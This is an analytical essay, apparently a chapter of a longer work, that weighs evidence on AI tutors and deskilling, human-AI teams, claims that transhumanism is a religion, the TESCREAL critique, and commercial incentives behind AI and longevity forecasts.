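The most alarming result comes from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without a chatbot built into the course website. Among sections of the same course, access to the chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations.

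These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. Only about 15% of the students with access tried the chatbot even once, and about 40% of those had a single session (Bartanen 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). If the chatbot harmed only the students who used it, they would have had to lose an average of about 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 standard deviations. A loss that size would take an average student into the bottom 1%, which is not believable. Perhaps having access to the chatbot encouraged students to use other AI tools, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance in how they taught and graded.

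Bartanen also objects to calling the chatbot a tutor, because only two instructors had its tutoring mode on at the end of the term. Most of the students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The trial is a good reason not to assume that a university chatbot will help, but it doesn't show that using one lowers grades.

A larger trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays with simulated clients. The study enrolled 7,200 students, and scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations.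 The confidence interval for the lower figure barely excludes zero, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite an average gain of 0.47 from active learning, in which students solve problems and discuss them in class instead of only listening. Even the best of these results is therefore an improvement in ordinary education, and well within what human teachers already achieve.

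### Losing a skill

Relying on AI may keep students from learning new skills, and it could cause experienced workers to lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

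With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. A trial that compared only colonoscopies done after AI arrived would therefore show a gain of about 3 points from AI, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may likewise come from doctors getting worse at working without AI. The American study is useful here because it compared hospitals with and without the devices. Doctors at the hospitals without them had no such device at work to become dependent on, and those with AI still found more.

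The Polish study was not a randomised experiment, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection also fell most at centres where it had been unusually high, which would happen if their earlier results were partly luck.

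In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese team (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years as they moved between rooms with and without AI. Their detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at the start may even have improved. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the team wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much to support a firm conclusion. For example, three months of constant reliance on AI could easily affect doctors differently from three years of alternating.

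Short experiments can rule out more of the alternative explanations. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, gave some of them GPT-5 to help, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and help from AI could have kept weak users from being excluded. When they repeated the experiment with a test of ability at the start, the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%.

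People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. The participants chose how to use it, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. The AI users had missed some practice, and with no reward for correct answers, some may have stopped trying, but they wouldn't have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour.

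### A person and an AI against the AI alone

The best summary of research on human-AI teams is still a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. People with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams usually beat both when the person was better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Compared with the better of the two alone, teams did relatively well at creating text, images and other content, and worst at choosing between options.

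Those experiments date from before mid-2023, and many used AI that is primitive by current standards. Later evidence from medicine suggests that better AI leaves people less to add. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, those who used GPT-4 to diagnose difficult cases scored 76%, and those who worked without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In 2025 OpenAI asked doctors to improve its models' answers to health questions. The doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but not those of models released seven months later.

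These experiments probably underestimate what people contribute, because the researchers choose the problem and usually let the person overrule the AI on every case. At work, people also decide which problems are worth solving and which parts to hand over to the AI. A woman who can't program but uses AI to build an app for her shop has gained a real power, even if she didn't improve a line of the code. But she gained it the way someone does by hiring a programmer, and few people would say that hiring a programmer enhances the employer's mind.

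### Calculator or substitute

People have worried about such tools before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. Teachers had similar fears about calculators, but Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators had not held back students' mathematical skills, even on tests taken without them. On an optimistic reading, AI will also take over some routine work and free people for harder thinking. The Sierra Leone trial and the trial at 19 universities support this reading. So does *StudentBench* (2026), which randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It found that the two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains.

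The pessimistic reading is that AI replaces the thinking itself. A student with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, but a chatbot can do that too. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot and the people who asked GPT-5 for answers fit this reading. The Polish doctors may fit it too, though that evidence is weaker.

The way people use AI explains much of the difference. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed 52 causal studies of AI in schools in November 2026, found that it is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand new material. In Sierra Leone, students sought a direct answer in only 5% of their conversations with the tutor. Withholding answers helps, but students also have to use the tool, as the Tennessee trial showed. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found the most promising results on delayed tests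 when students had to get several problems right in a row before moving on, with AI help built in. Even those gains were only marginally significant.

Teachers seem to matter as well, since they planned how students would use AI in both of the successful classroom trials. But FutureEd describes a randomised trial in which teachers received an AI assistant for their own work, and their students became less motivated. Students of the weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suggested that teachers might be using AI "as a crutch".

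Some lost skills don't matter. Few adults miss being able to do long division, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. Losing a skill that people need for checking the AI is more serious. In the trainee example, users could correct 4 of the AI's 10 mistakes only because they still knew something about the subject. If their ability kept falling, they would catch fewer mistakes each year, until they could do no better than accept every answer.

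## Testing the charge that transhumanism is a faith

Someone who accepts every answer from a machine they cannot check is treating it as an oracle. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn knew this attitude from Bible college, where her teachers told her that if a doctrine seemed unethical, it was because God's ways were higher than hers. In On the Media's *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, she says people have defended opaque algorithms in much the same way, arguing that the machines have more data and understand the world better than we do.

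Several writers, including O'Gieblyn, think that transhumanism as a whole is close to a religion, though it uses the language of engineering. Rehak makes a similar charge with the phrase "transhumanist zealots". The charge is serious if it means that transhumanists would believe their forecasts whatever the evidence, but the critics often mean something milder.

### The case for the comparison

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Christians began to connect the useful arts with redemption in the ninth century, and came to see technology as a way for humankind to recover its lost divinity. In his view, modern engineers inherited this hope. The Publishers Weekly review of the book quotes him as saying that AI advocates "wax eloquent" about immortality and resurrection by machine.

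Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, thinks Noble may have the order of events backwards. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, he notes that the horse collar, more windmills and new ways of making glass all came before the prophecies of Joachim of Fiore, which he takes to be Noble's first major example of a religious motive. Barnes suspects that people wanted better tools anyway and, in a Christian society, had to show that their work was godly. He also complains that Noble quotes religious astronauts and biologists without saying how many of their colleagues agreed with them. Much of the writing on this subject has the same weakness, because it relies on quotations from a few famous people.

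Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, made a more exact comparison between the books of Moravec and Kurzweil and ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In those texts, good people suffer in a world under the power of evil, but God will soon defeat evil and found a new kingdom, where the saved will live forever in glorified bodies. In what Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI, the limits of the body (slow learning, quick forgetting and death) take the place of evil. Evolution takes the place of God and guarantees the outcome. The new kingdom is cyberspace, where uploaded minds will live forever.

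In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Gray identified other precursors of Kurzweil's ideas. They included the Gnostics, who thought of human beings as souls condemned to live in a dark material world, and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected the universe to become a single self-aware being. Gray saw no sign that Kurzweil had read any of them.

Kurzweil has given his critics plenty to quote.

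| Religious theme | Kurzweil's version |
|---|---|
| A coming break in history | In 2045, "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" |
| New bodies | Uploaded people will live on the web, "projecting bodies wherever they need or want them" |
| Immortality | People who keep up with the research can "live long enough to live forever" |
| Resurrection of the dead | AI will recreate his father from the papers and mementos he has kept |
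| A purpose for the universe | "To move toward greater intelligence and knowledge" |
| God | Asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet" |

Fisher and Severini, who report Kurzweil's "Not yet" answer about God, call him coy about the comparison with religion. Geraci finds him honest about it, since Kurzweil has described his work as a spiritual quest and written about the need for a new religion. The answer may also have been more serious than it sounds. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity would "infuse the universe with spirit", and that evolution was moving towards this conception of God.

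Kurzweil's hope of recreating his father is the easiest of these to compare with existing technology. O'Gieblyn describes a storage unit in Massachusetts full of his father's belongings. Kurzweil and his daughter Amy have also made a chatbot that answers questions with sentences his father wrote. The chatbot is a moving way to read old letters, but it falls far short of recreating him.

Scholars of religion see differences as well. Geraci and Robinson credit the theologian Noreen Herzfeld with pointing out early on that digital immortality conflicts with most of what Christianity promises. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who criticises transhumanism from a Jewish perspective, calls it a "secularist faith" because it expects technology to save people and leaves God out.

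### What the comparison can show

A critic who calls transhumanism a religion might mean that it looks like one, that it does for its followers what religion does for other people, or that its followers would keep believing it whatever the evidence.

Transhumanism does resemble a religion, but the resemblance is weak evidence about whether its forecasts are true. Religions promise what people want most, including long life and reunion with the dead. Any technology that aimed at the same things would look religious, even if it worked. Gray concedes that the similarities he found do not by themselves invalidate Kurzweil's arguments, and Geraci says his concern does not depend on whether the predictions are accurate.

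Geraci claims that Western hopes for uploading come from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan, where factories often had Shinto priests perform rituals for new robots in the early days of industrial robotics, and where popular books about robotics don't have the same apocalyptic agenda. Comparing two cultures can't establish that religion is the cause, because they differ in many other ways. People who fear death might also arrive at similar hopes without the influence of those beliefs.

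Transhumanism can also give people some of what religion gives them. Geraci borrows the term "authentic fake" from the historian David Chidester, who uses it for a fraudulent set of practices that still gives people a community, a purpose and a sense of transcendence. O'Gieblyn's own story fits this description. She stopped believing in Christianity, felt lost for a long time, and became obsessed with transhumanism after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. She noticed only years later that Kurzweil was promising much of what her church had promised, including perfected bodies and the raising of the dead.

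But comfort wasn't the only reason O'Gieblyn accepted his forecasts. In Wenger's *An Interview with Wired's Spiritual Advisor Meghan O'Gieblyn*, she says they convinced her partly because they rested on Moore's law and so seemed scientific. A belief can fill the place of a religion in someone's life and still depend on evidence, as hers did to some extent before she gave it up.

Only the charge that transhumanists would believe regardless of the evidence bears on how far to trust them.

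Gray's best objection to Kurzweil holds whether or not Kurzweil's ideas resemble religious ones. Kurzweil treats evolution as a process that aims at greater order, and he calls greater order progress. But evolution has no aim in Darwin's theory, and no measurement can show that order is good. Kurzweil is therefore wrong to present these ideas as science, and without them he has less reason to call the merger with machines a destiny.

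### Whether forecasters expect AI to save them

If people believed in AI because they feared death, we might expect them to predict that it would arrive in time to save them. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that experts do this, predicting that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

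Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law. They started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong, who also had volunteers mark Kurzweil's forecasts, reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster was likely to die, and they compared that date with the predicted one.

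Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, nine or ten would have fallen in that window. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

Kurzweil fits it. He was 51 when he published the 2029 date in 1999, and an American man of that age could expect to live to about 78, an age Kurzweil would reach in 2026. But so many forecasters would fit by chance that his fit is weak evidence about his reasons.

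Armstrong and Sotala did find that many forecasters placed AI between 16 and 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away to embarrass them during their career. The experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. These results suggest that forecasters relied more on habit or intuition than on knowledge, but they are not a sign of religious belief. Kurzweil's forecast, made thirty years ahead, also falls outside that range.

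The test could have missed some wishful thinking. Someone who hoped that AI would save them should be happy with any date before their death, but a 40-year-old who predicted AI within ten years would not have counted as a match. The test also covered only predictions about AI, and hope may have more influence on predictions about ageing, because the forecaster's survival depends directly on the answer. Kurzweil's date for outrunning ageing, for example, has kept moving but is still within his possible lifetime. Researchers could collect predictions about ageing and test them in the same way.

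The study is also evidence about the movement. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, named after the idea under examination, had collected the predictions, and Armstrong worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. They tested an embarrassing theory about people like themselves and published the finding that expert forecasts in their field looked no better than non-experts' forecasts.

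### What transhumanists say they believe

Surveys show that the movement is mostly secular and that its members disagree about the future. The sociologist Hughes (2007) describes surveys that the World Transhumanist Association ran in 2004 and 2005. More than 1,100 members replied, about 45% of them from the United States. Most were secular, but the rest included Christians, Buddhists, Jews and pagans.

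A later poll covered readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank closely linked to transhumanism. According to Smith (2012), a hostile critic, about 60% were atheists and 11% agnostics. These percentages correspond to a sample of only 167 people, so they are a rough guide at best.

Counting atheists cannot refute critics who say that technology has taken God's place. Knowing how many transhumanists expect something like an apocalypse would help more. The World Transhumanist Association's survey of January 2008 included a similar question. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reports that almost a third of respondents predicted "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040" because of new technologies. About two-thirds did not, which weakens the claim that the apocalypse is the movement's central doctrine. Reynolds took "cataclysmic"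 to mean harmful and accused the members of promoting technologies they expected to cause a disaster. Some respondents may have meant only that the change would be sudden and violent.

Transhumanists agree more about what they want. In a 2012 survey that IEET published, 85% listed brain enhancement among their top ambitions, 80% radical life extension and 72% immortality. About 39% of respondents named Kurzweil among the transhumanists they most admired, behind the physicist Stephen Hawking at 46%. Kurzweil is clearly important to the movement, but most respondents did not name him even though they could choose several people.

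In 2018 the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in Finland studied who approves of uploading by asking people to judge a fictional scientist who transfers his mind to a computer. Across several studies with 952 participants, people who knew more science fiction tended to approve, while people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared strongly about purity tended to condemn him. In one study, people who were more anxious about death were also more accepting.

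That last result fits the idea that uploading appeals to the same fear as the promise of heaven. But the participants were members of the public judging whether the scientist had acted well in a story where the procedure worked. A person could approve of uploading and still think nobody will ever manage it.

None of this shows how firmly transhumanists hold their beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to ask them for dated predictions, wait for the dates to pass and then question the same people again.

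### How believers respond when a date passes

The best-known study of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two other psychologists. They followed a small American group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted a great flood for December 1954. The psychologists reported that when no flood came, the believers became more committed and began looking for converts. That account is now doubtful, because in 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that Martin had recanted, the group had broken up, and the researchers had influenced its members. The case is therefore not a sound basis for assuming that believers always keep their belief after a predicted date passes.

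Kurzweil has graded his own forecasts generously and moved his date for outrunning ageing. His standard explanation for why people doubt him is that they think of history as linear when it is really exponential. This can accommodate almost any disappointing result, because exponential growth also starts slowly. It is the best evidence that he protects parts of his theory from refutation. But he has also bet money on his 2029 forecast and accepts that even a near miss would lose him the bet, which he would have little reason to do if no evidence could change his belief.

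Vinge changed his position more. In 1983 he thought the Singularity was certain. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, so people knew in advance what would count against him. In 2007 he gave a talk about what might happen if it never came. When philosophers later accused believers in the Singularity of relying on faith, Vinge replied that some of them probably did. He didn't mind, because he thought entrepreneurs without faith would fail less often but would also lose or delay many good inventions.

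Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, originally wanted superintelligent AI as soon as possible. He later became convinced that it would probably kill everyone, and he now campaigns for a worldwide halt to its development. It is hard to call this blind faith, since he gave up the hope he had organised his life around.

A critic could reply that Yudkowsky only exchanged heaven for hell. O'Gieblyn told Wenger that modern Western thought moves between expecting everything to get better and expecting everything to get worse, and that both expectations come from biblical prophecy. She may be right about their origin. But if optimism and pessimism both count as apocalyptic, the comparison can't distinguish a transhumanist who changes his mind completely from one who never does.

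### Replies from secular and religious transhumanists

Secular transhumanists usually answer that they rely on reason and can revise their views. Bostrom gives the movement a secular ancestry that includes Darwin, whose theory made it easier to think of present-day humans as an early stage of evolution, and Benjamin Franklin, who wished to be preserved with a few friends in a cask of Madeira and wake up to see America in a hundred years. In the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, Bostrom accepted that transhumanism might give people a sense of direction and purpose, as religion does, but said it differs because transhumanists try to achieve their aims in this world, through science and rational thought and without supernatural help.

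Max More wanted a philosophy without gods, worship or faith, and he published his Extropian Principles in numbered versions, revising them as he went. Fisher and Severini report that Sandberg found nine overlapping meanings of "singularity". A movement that can't agree on its central term is unlikely to have an orthodox creed, though the vagueness also makes failed predictions easier to excuse.

These replies show that transhumanism has no official doctrine that its members must accept. They are weaker evidence of how individual members behave, because anyone can promise to follow the evidence. Hughes, himself a transhumanist, thinks the religious description fits some members better than others. In a later essay, he lists "Singularitarian millennialism" as one strand of the movement, alongside libertarian, liberal, explicitly religious and radical democratic ones. Bostrom has tried to distance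 himself from talk of the Singularity, and Fisher and Severini include him among the critics who think Kurzweil crosses from science into religion.

Some transhumanists gladly accept the religious label. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members at the end of 2010, all of whom supported the Transhumanist Declaration. In its survey, 77% said they believed in God, and the same percentage belonged to the main Mormon church. Mormons traditionally believe that human beings can progress towards godhood, so they can accept more easily than most Christians that people should become far more than they are now.

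Cannon agrees that transhumanism often works as a religion that its followers fail to recognise. He sees nothing wrong with this, and he hopes that people will one day raise the dead. But on whether brain emulation will work, he says, "We don't know." He also rejects the Singularity as a goal, because he thinks people would almost certainly be doomed if they lost all ability to predict or control technology. On these two questions, Cannon, who openly calls his transhumanism religious, is more cautious than Kurzweil, who presents his as science. Belief in God is therefore a poor measure of how dogmatic a transhumanist is.

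### TESCREAL and eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more political version of the charge. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to an online community that tries to reason better and is much concerned with AI. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

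Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres is a philosopher who used to be a transhumanist. They argue that these movements share members, institutions and ideals, and together help explain why companies are trying to build human-level AI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that the values behind much of this effort come from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument as a history of eugenics in two waves. In the first, reformers and governments tried to control who had children, sometimes by sterilising people against their will. The second began when genetic engineering and related technologies made it conceivable to alter people directly, and Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this wave.

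Transhumanism has some historical links to eugenics. Julian Huxley became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after he published "Transhumanism". Critics also cite an email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996, in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in 2023. The email is good evidence that at least one of the movement's leaders had ranked human groups as the old eugenicists did, but it is not enough to establish how common such views are.

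Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, extends the argument to people who would replace biological humans altogether. The essay opens with the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated before answering yes when a *New York Times* interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel wants to transform his body but keep it, and he told the interviewer that he did not want to become a computer program. Torres applies the term "digital eugenics" only to people who would give up biology. Some hope to upload themselves, and others want independent AI systems to succeed humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium on the second idea in a San Francisco mansion in 2025.

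Torres has found a real difference that the word "transhumanism" can hide, between wanting AI to enhance people and wanting it to replace them. It is less clear why both ideas count as eugenics. The first eugenicists did great harm because they ranked groups of people and used the law to stop some of them from having children. An adult who wants to upload her own mind may be making a fatal mistake, but she isn't doing either of those things. The comparison would be much stronger if governments or employers pressured people to change themselves, or if only favoured groups were allowed to remain as they were.

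The acronym also puts opponents in the same group. Yudkowsky, a leading Rationalist, wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, while other people covered by the label want to speed it up. They all believe such AI would transform the world, so the term may help a historian trace the origins of that belief, but it is a poor guide to what any of them wants governments to do. Cosmism, one of the seven movements, was chosen by only three respondents (1.8%) in the IEET poll.

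Cannon objects to a similar generalization by another critic, the physicist and neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín, who accused transhumanists of being willing to sacrifice living people for the sake of a vast future population. Cannon says very few transhumanists think this way, and he believes actual people should always matter more than possible ones. He gives no figures for how many agree with him, but Gómez-Marín would also need figures to show that the extreme view is typical.

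Gebru and Torres's argument from ancestry is weaker as a test of whether the technology will work. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which medical researchers still use because it gives correct results. Likewise, whether an implant improves memory doesn't depend on what Huxley believed. History is more useful for judging what people plan to do with the implant. Eugenicists were confident that they knew which traits made a person better, and gave little weight to people who disagreed. Anyone who now offers to improve human beings should have to say who chose the improvements and whether people can refuse them.

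Gebru and Torres also make an objection that doesn't depend on ancestry. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but can't properly test one meant to do everything, because nobody can specify all the conditions in which it has to work safely. Kurzweil's plan would connect such a system to the human brain. Even someone who rejects the rest of the TESCREAL argument would need to know how the system's makers had tested it.

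## Testing the charge that the story serves commercial interests

The companies that would have to test an AI system before anyone connected it to a brain also make money when people believe in it. Rehak's remark that proponents of transhumanism profit from their story is easier to check than the charge that transhumanism is a faith, because prices, investment rounds and securities filings are on record. Companies can profit from a vision of enhancement directly, by selling products to people who share it, or indirectly, by attracting investors or persuading governments not to regulate them.

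### Selling to people who want to be ready

Kurzweil wrote two health books with Terry Grossman, a Colorado doctor: *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever", and *Transcend* (2009). Both advised readers on how to survive until better medicine arrived. The two men also founded Ray & Terry's Longevity Products, which sold the kinds of supplements the books recommended.

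Kurzweil's forecast can sell supplements in a way that an ordinary health claim can't. If escape velocity is coming soon and diligent people will reach it first, customers have a reason to buy now, and they can't tell for decades whether they got what they paid for. US law lets companies sell supplements without first proving that they work. But a label that promises to support some function of the body must add that the product is not intended to treat or prevent any disease, so the label promises much less than living forever.

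Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded with Diamandis, sold the forecast itself. In 2010 *The New York Times* reported that executives paid up to $15,000 for a nine-day course to hear how exponential technologies would change their industries. Diamandis also co-founded Fountain Life, whose clinics charge members about $20,000 a year for scans and tests meant to help them live longer.

These are real conflicts of interest, but they don't explain why Kurzweil makes his forecasts. He had already built and sold several technology companies, and he published the 2029 date before he and Grossman went into business. He also takes many pills himself. The sales are more likely to have affected what he emphasises, since someone selling supplements has little reason to remind customers that escape velocity was once predicted for 2011.

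### Raising money on a small chance

Far more money comes from investors. A venture capital fund expects most of its companies to fail and a few to repay everything, so it cares about the size of a possible success as well as its likelihood. Suppose an investor thinks that an implant company has a 1% chance of one day being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring the wait, the company is worth

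1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Persuading the investor that the chance is 2% rather than 1% doubles the value to $20 billion, and no experiment available today could show which estimate is right. A vision can therefore be worth billions to a company even if its investors think it probably won't come true.

| Company | Aim | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Implants for paralysis, then for wider use | $650 million in June 2025, at a valuation of about $9 billion |
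| Merge Labs | Connecting brains to AI without wires in the brain | About $250 million by its launch in January 2026, at a reported valuation of $850 million |
| Altos Labs | Reversing disease by rejuvenating cells | $3 billion at its launch in January 2022 |
| Retro Biosciences | Adding ten years to healthy life | $180 million from Sam Altman, disclosed in 2023 |
| NewLimit | Reprogramming old cells | $130 million in May 2025 |

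Neuralink's valuation is close to the $10 billion in the example, but this doesn't prove that its investors were paying for symbiosis with AI. Only five people had the implant when the company announced the round, so investors were clearly paying for future sales, but those sales could be medical. About 300,000 Americans live with a spinal cord injury. If a tenth of them eventually bought an implant for $100,000 each, Neuralink would take in $3 billion, not counting sales abroad or to people with ALS or blindness. An optimist could justify much of the valuation from medical sales alone.

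Altman's commercial interests overlap more than most. He runs OpenAI, which is the largest investor in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded. OpenAI also built a special model to help Retro redesign the proteins that make old cells behave like young ones. Altman predicts that AI will transform biology and that people will merge with machines, and he has helped to fund companies working on both.

Investors do punish failure when they can see it. Unity Biotechnology, whose early backers included Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel, made drugs to remove senescent cells and went public in 2018. Two years later its arthritis drug did no better than a placebo and the share price collapsed. In 2025 the company began winding down. Investors could see the failure because Unity had promised a measurable result in a particular disease, which a trial could test.

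### Promises too distant to check

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how some promises outlast ordinary hype, which forms around a product or a breakthrough and fades when people are disappointed. In "deep hype", a company or movement promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can verify the promise now, so attention and investment can continue for much longer.

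According to this argument, uncertainty helps the people raising money. Researchers disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, and its promoters describe uses for it that range from cheaper goods to colonising the galaxy. Its commercial value is vague too. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI partly by whether it could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company that promises a better form of insulin has to deliver it, but a broader promise can survive the failure of any particular product.

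In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". That forecast is hard to check, because two thousand days from then is March 2030 and five thousand is June 2038. Other forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves lists are easier to check. Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026. Kurzweil has bet money on his 2029 date. "Deep hype" is a good description of predictions about nanorobots in the brain and a universe full of intelligence, but not of a dated forecast with an agreed test.

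Belsunces Gonçalves also thinks that changes in these timelines often reflect funding cycles. That could well be true, but a selection of public statements can't establish it. Researchers would have to collect every dated forecast by a company's leaders, compare the dates with its funding rounds, and check whether academics with nothing to sell changed their forecasts at the same times. If they did, both groups might have been responding to the same new models.

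### Presenting the future as settled

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first to fund Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million and backs candidates who favour light regulation. In November 2026 Brockman said that AI could eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

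Andreessen is right that delaying an effective treatment causes deaths. But he assumes that AI will produce the treatment and that a particular safety rule would delay it. He also counts the deaths that regulation might cause but not those it might prevent.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looks for a subtler version of the same strategy in two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (which shares its title with the book chapter on Kurzweil). Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but still makes prophecies. Each presents advanced AI as the next stage of history, so that people who want another path seem behind the times. Each admits serious risks but fits them into an optimistic story. Each also implies that companies like his own are indispensable, but does not describe them as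 businesses with something to sell.

Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, and the two men lead rival companies with different attitudes to risk. Barkett argues that they had good reasons to sound different, so the essays' similarity probably comes at least partly from their companies' shared position. He doesn't rule out imitation or common market pressures, and he accepts that close reading can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

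The charge lacks a comparison with people who had no AI company. Vinge called the Singularity certain in 1983, while teaching at a university, and Henry Adams extrapolated to a similar climax before the First World War. Running an AI company therefore can't be the only reason people present a transformation as inevitable. Some of the rhetorical moves are also hard to avoid. A writer who discusses the risks of AI in a hopeful essay is making what Barkett calls a "qualified acknowledgment", but one who ignored them would look like a propagandist.

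The companies' political behaviour differs more than their rhetoric. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Amodei's later essays also make it hard to claim that he wants rules to look futile. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) said that transparency laws and export controls on chips were not enough. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company, and would limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI.

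Amodei does treat the question of whether companies should build powerful AI as closed, which leaves readers to discuss only how they should build it. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) described AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In the November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The essay also supports Barkett's point about indispensability. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry by example, and that this works better when it is the leading company, so his argument for safety also requires commercial success.

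Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He replies that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", and notes that Amodei is leading the race he proposes to slow. A leading company can benefit from rules that are expensive for smaller rivals. But a wait before new models can do research would hurt Anthropic too, because its models increasingly carry out its research.

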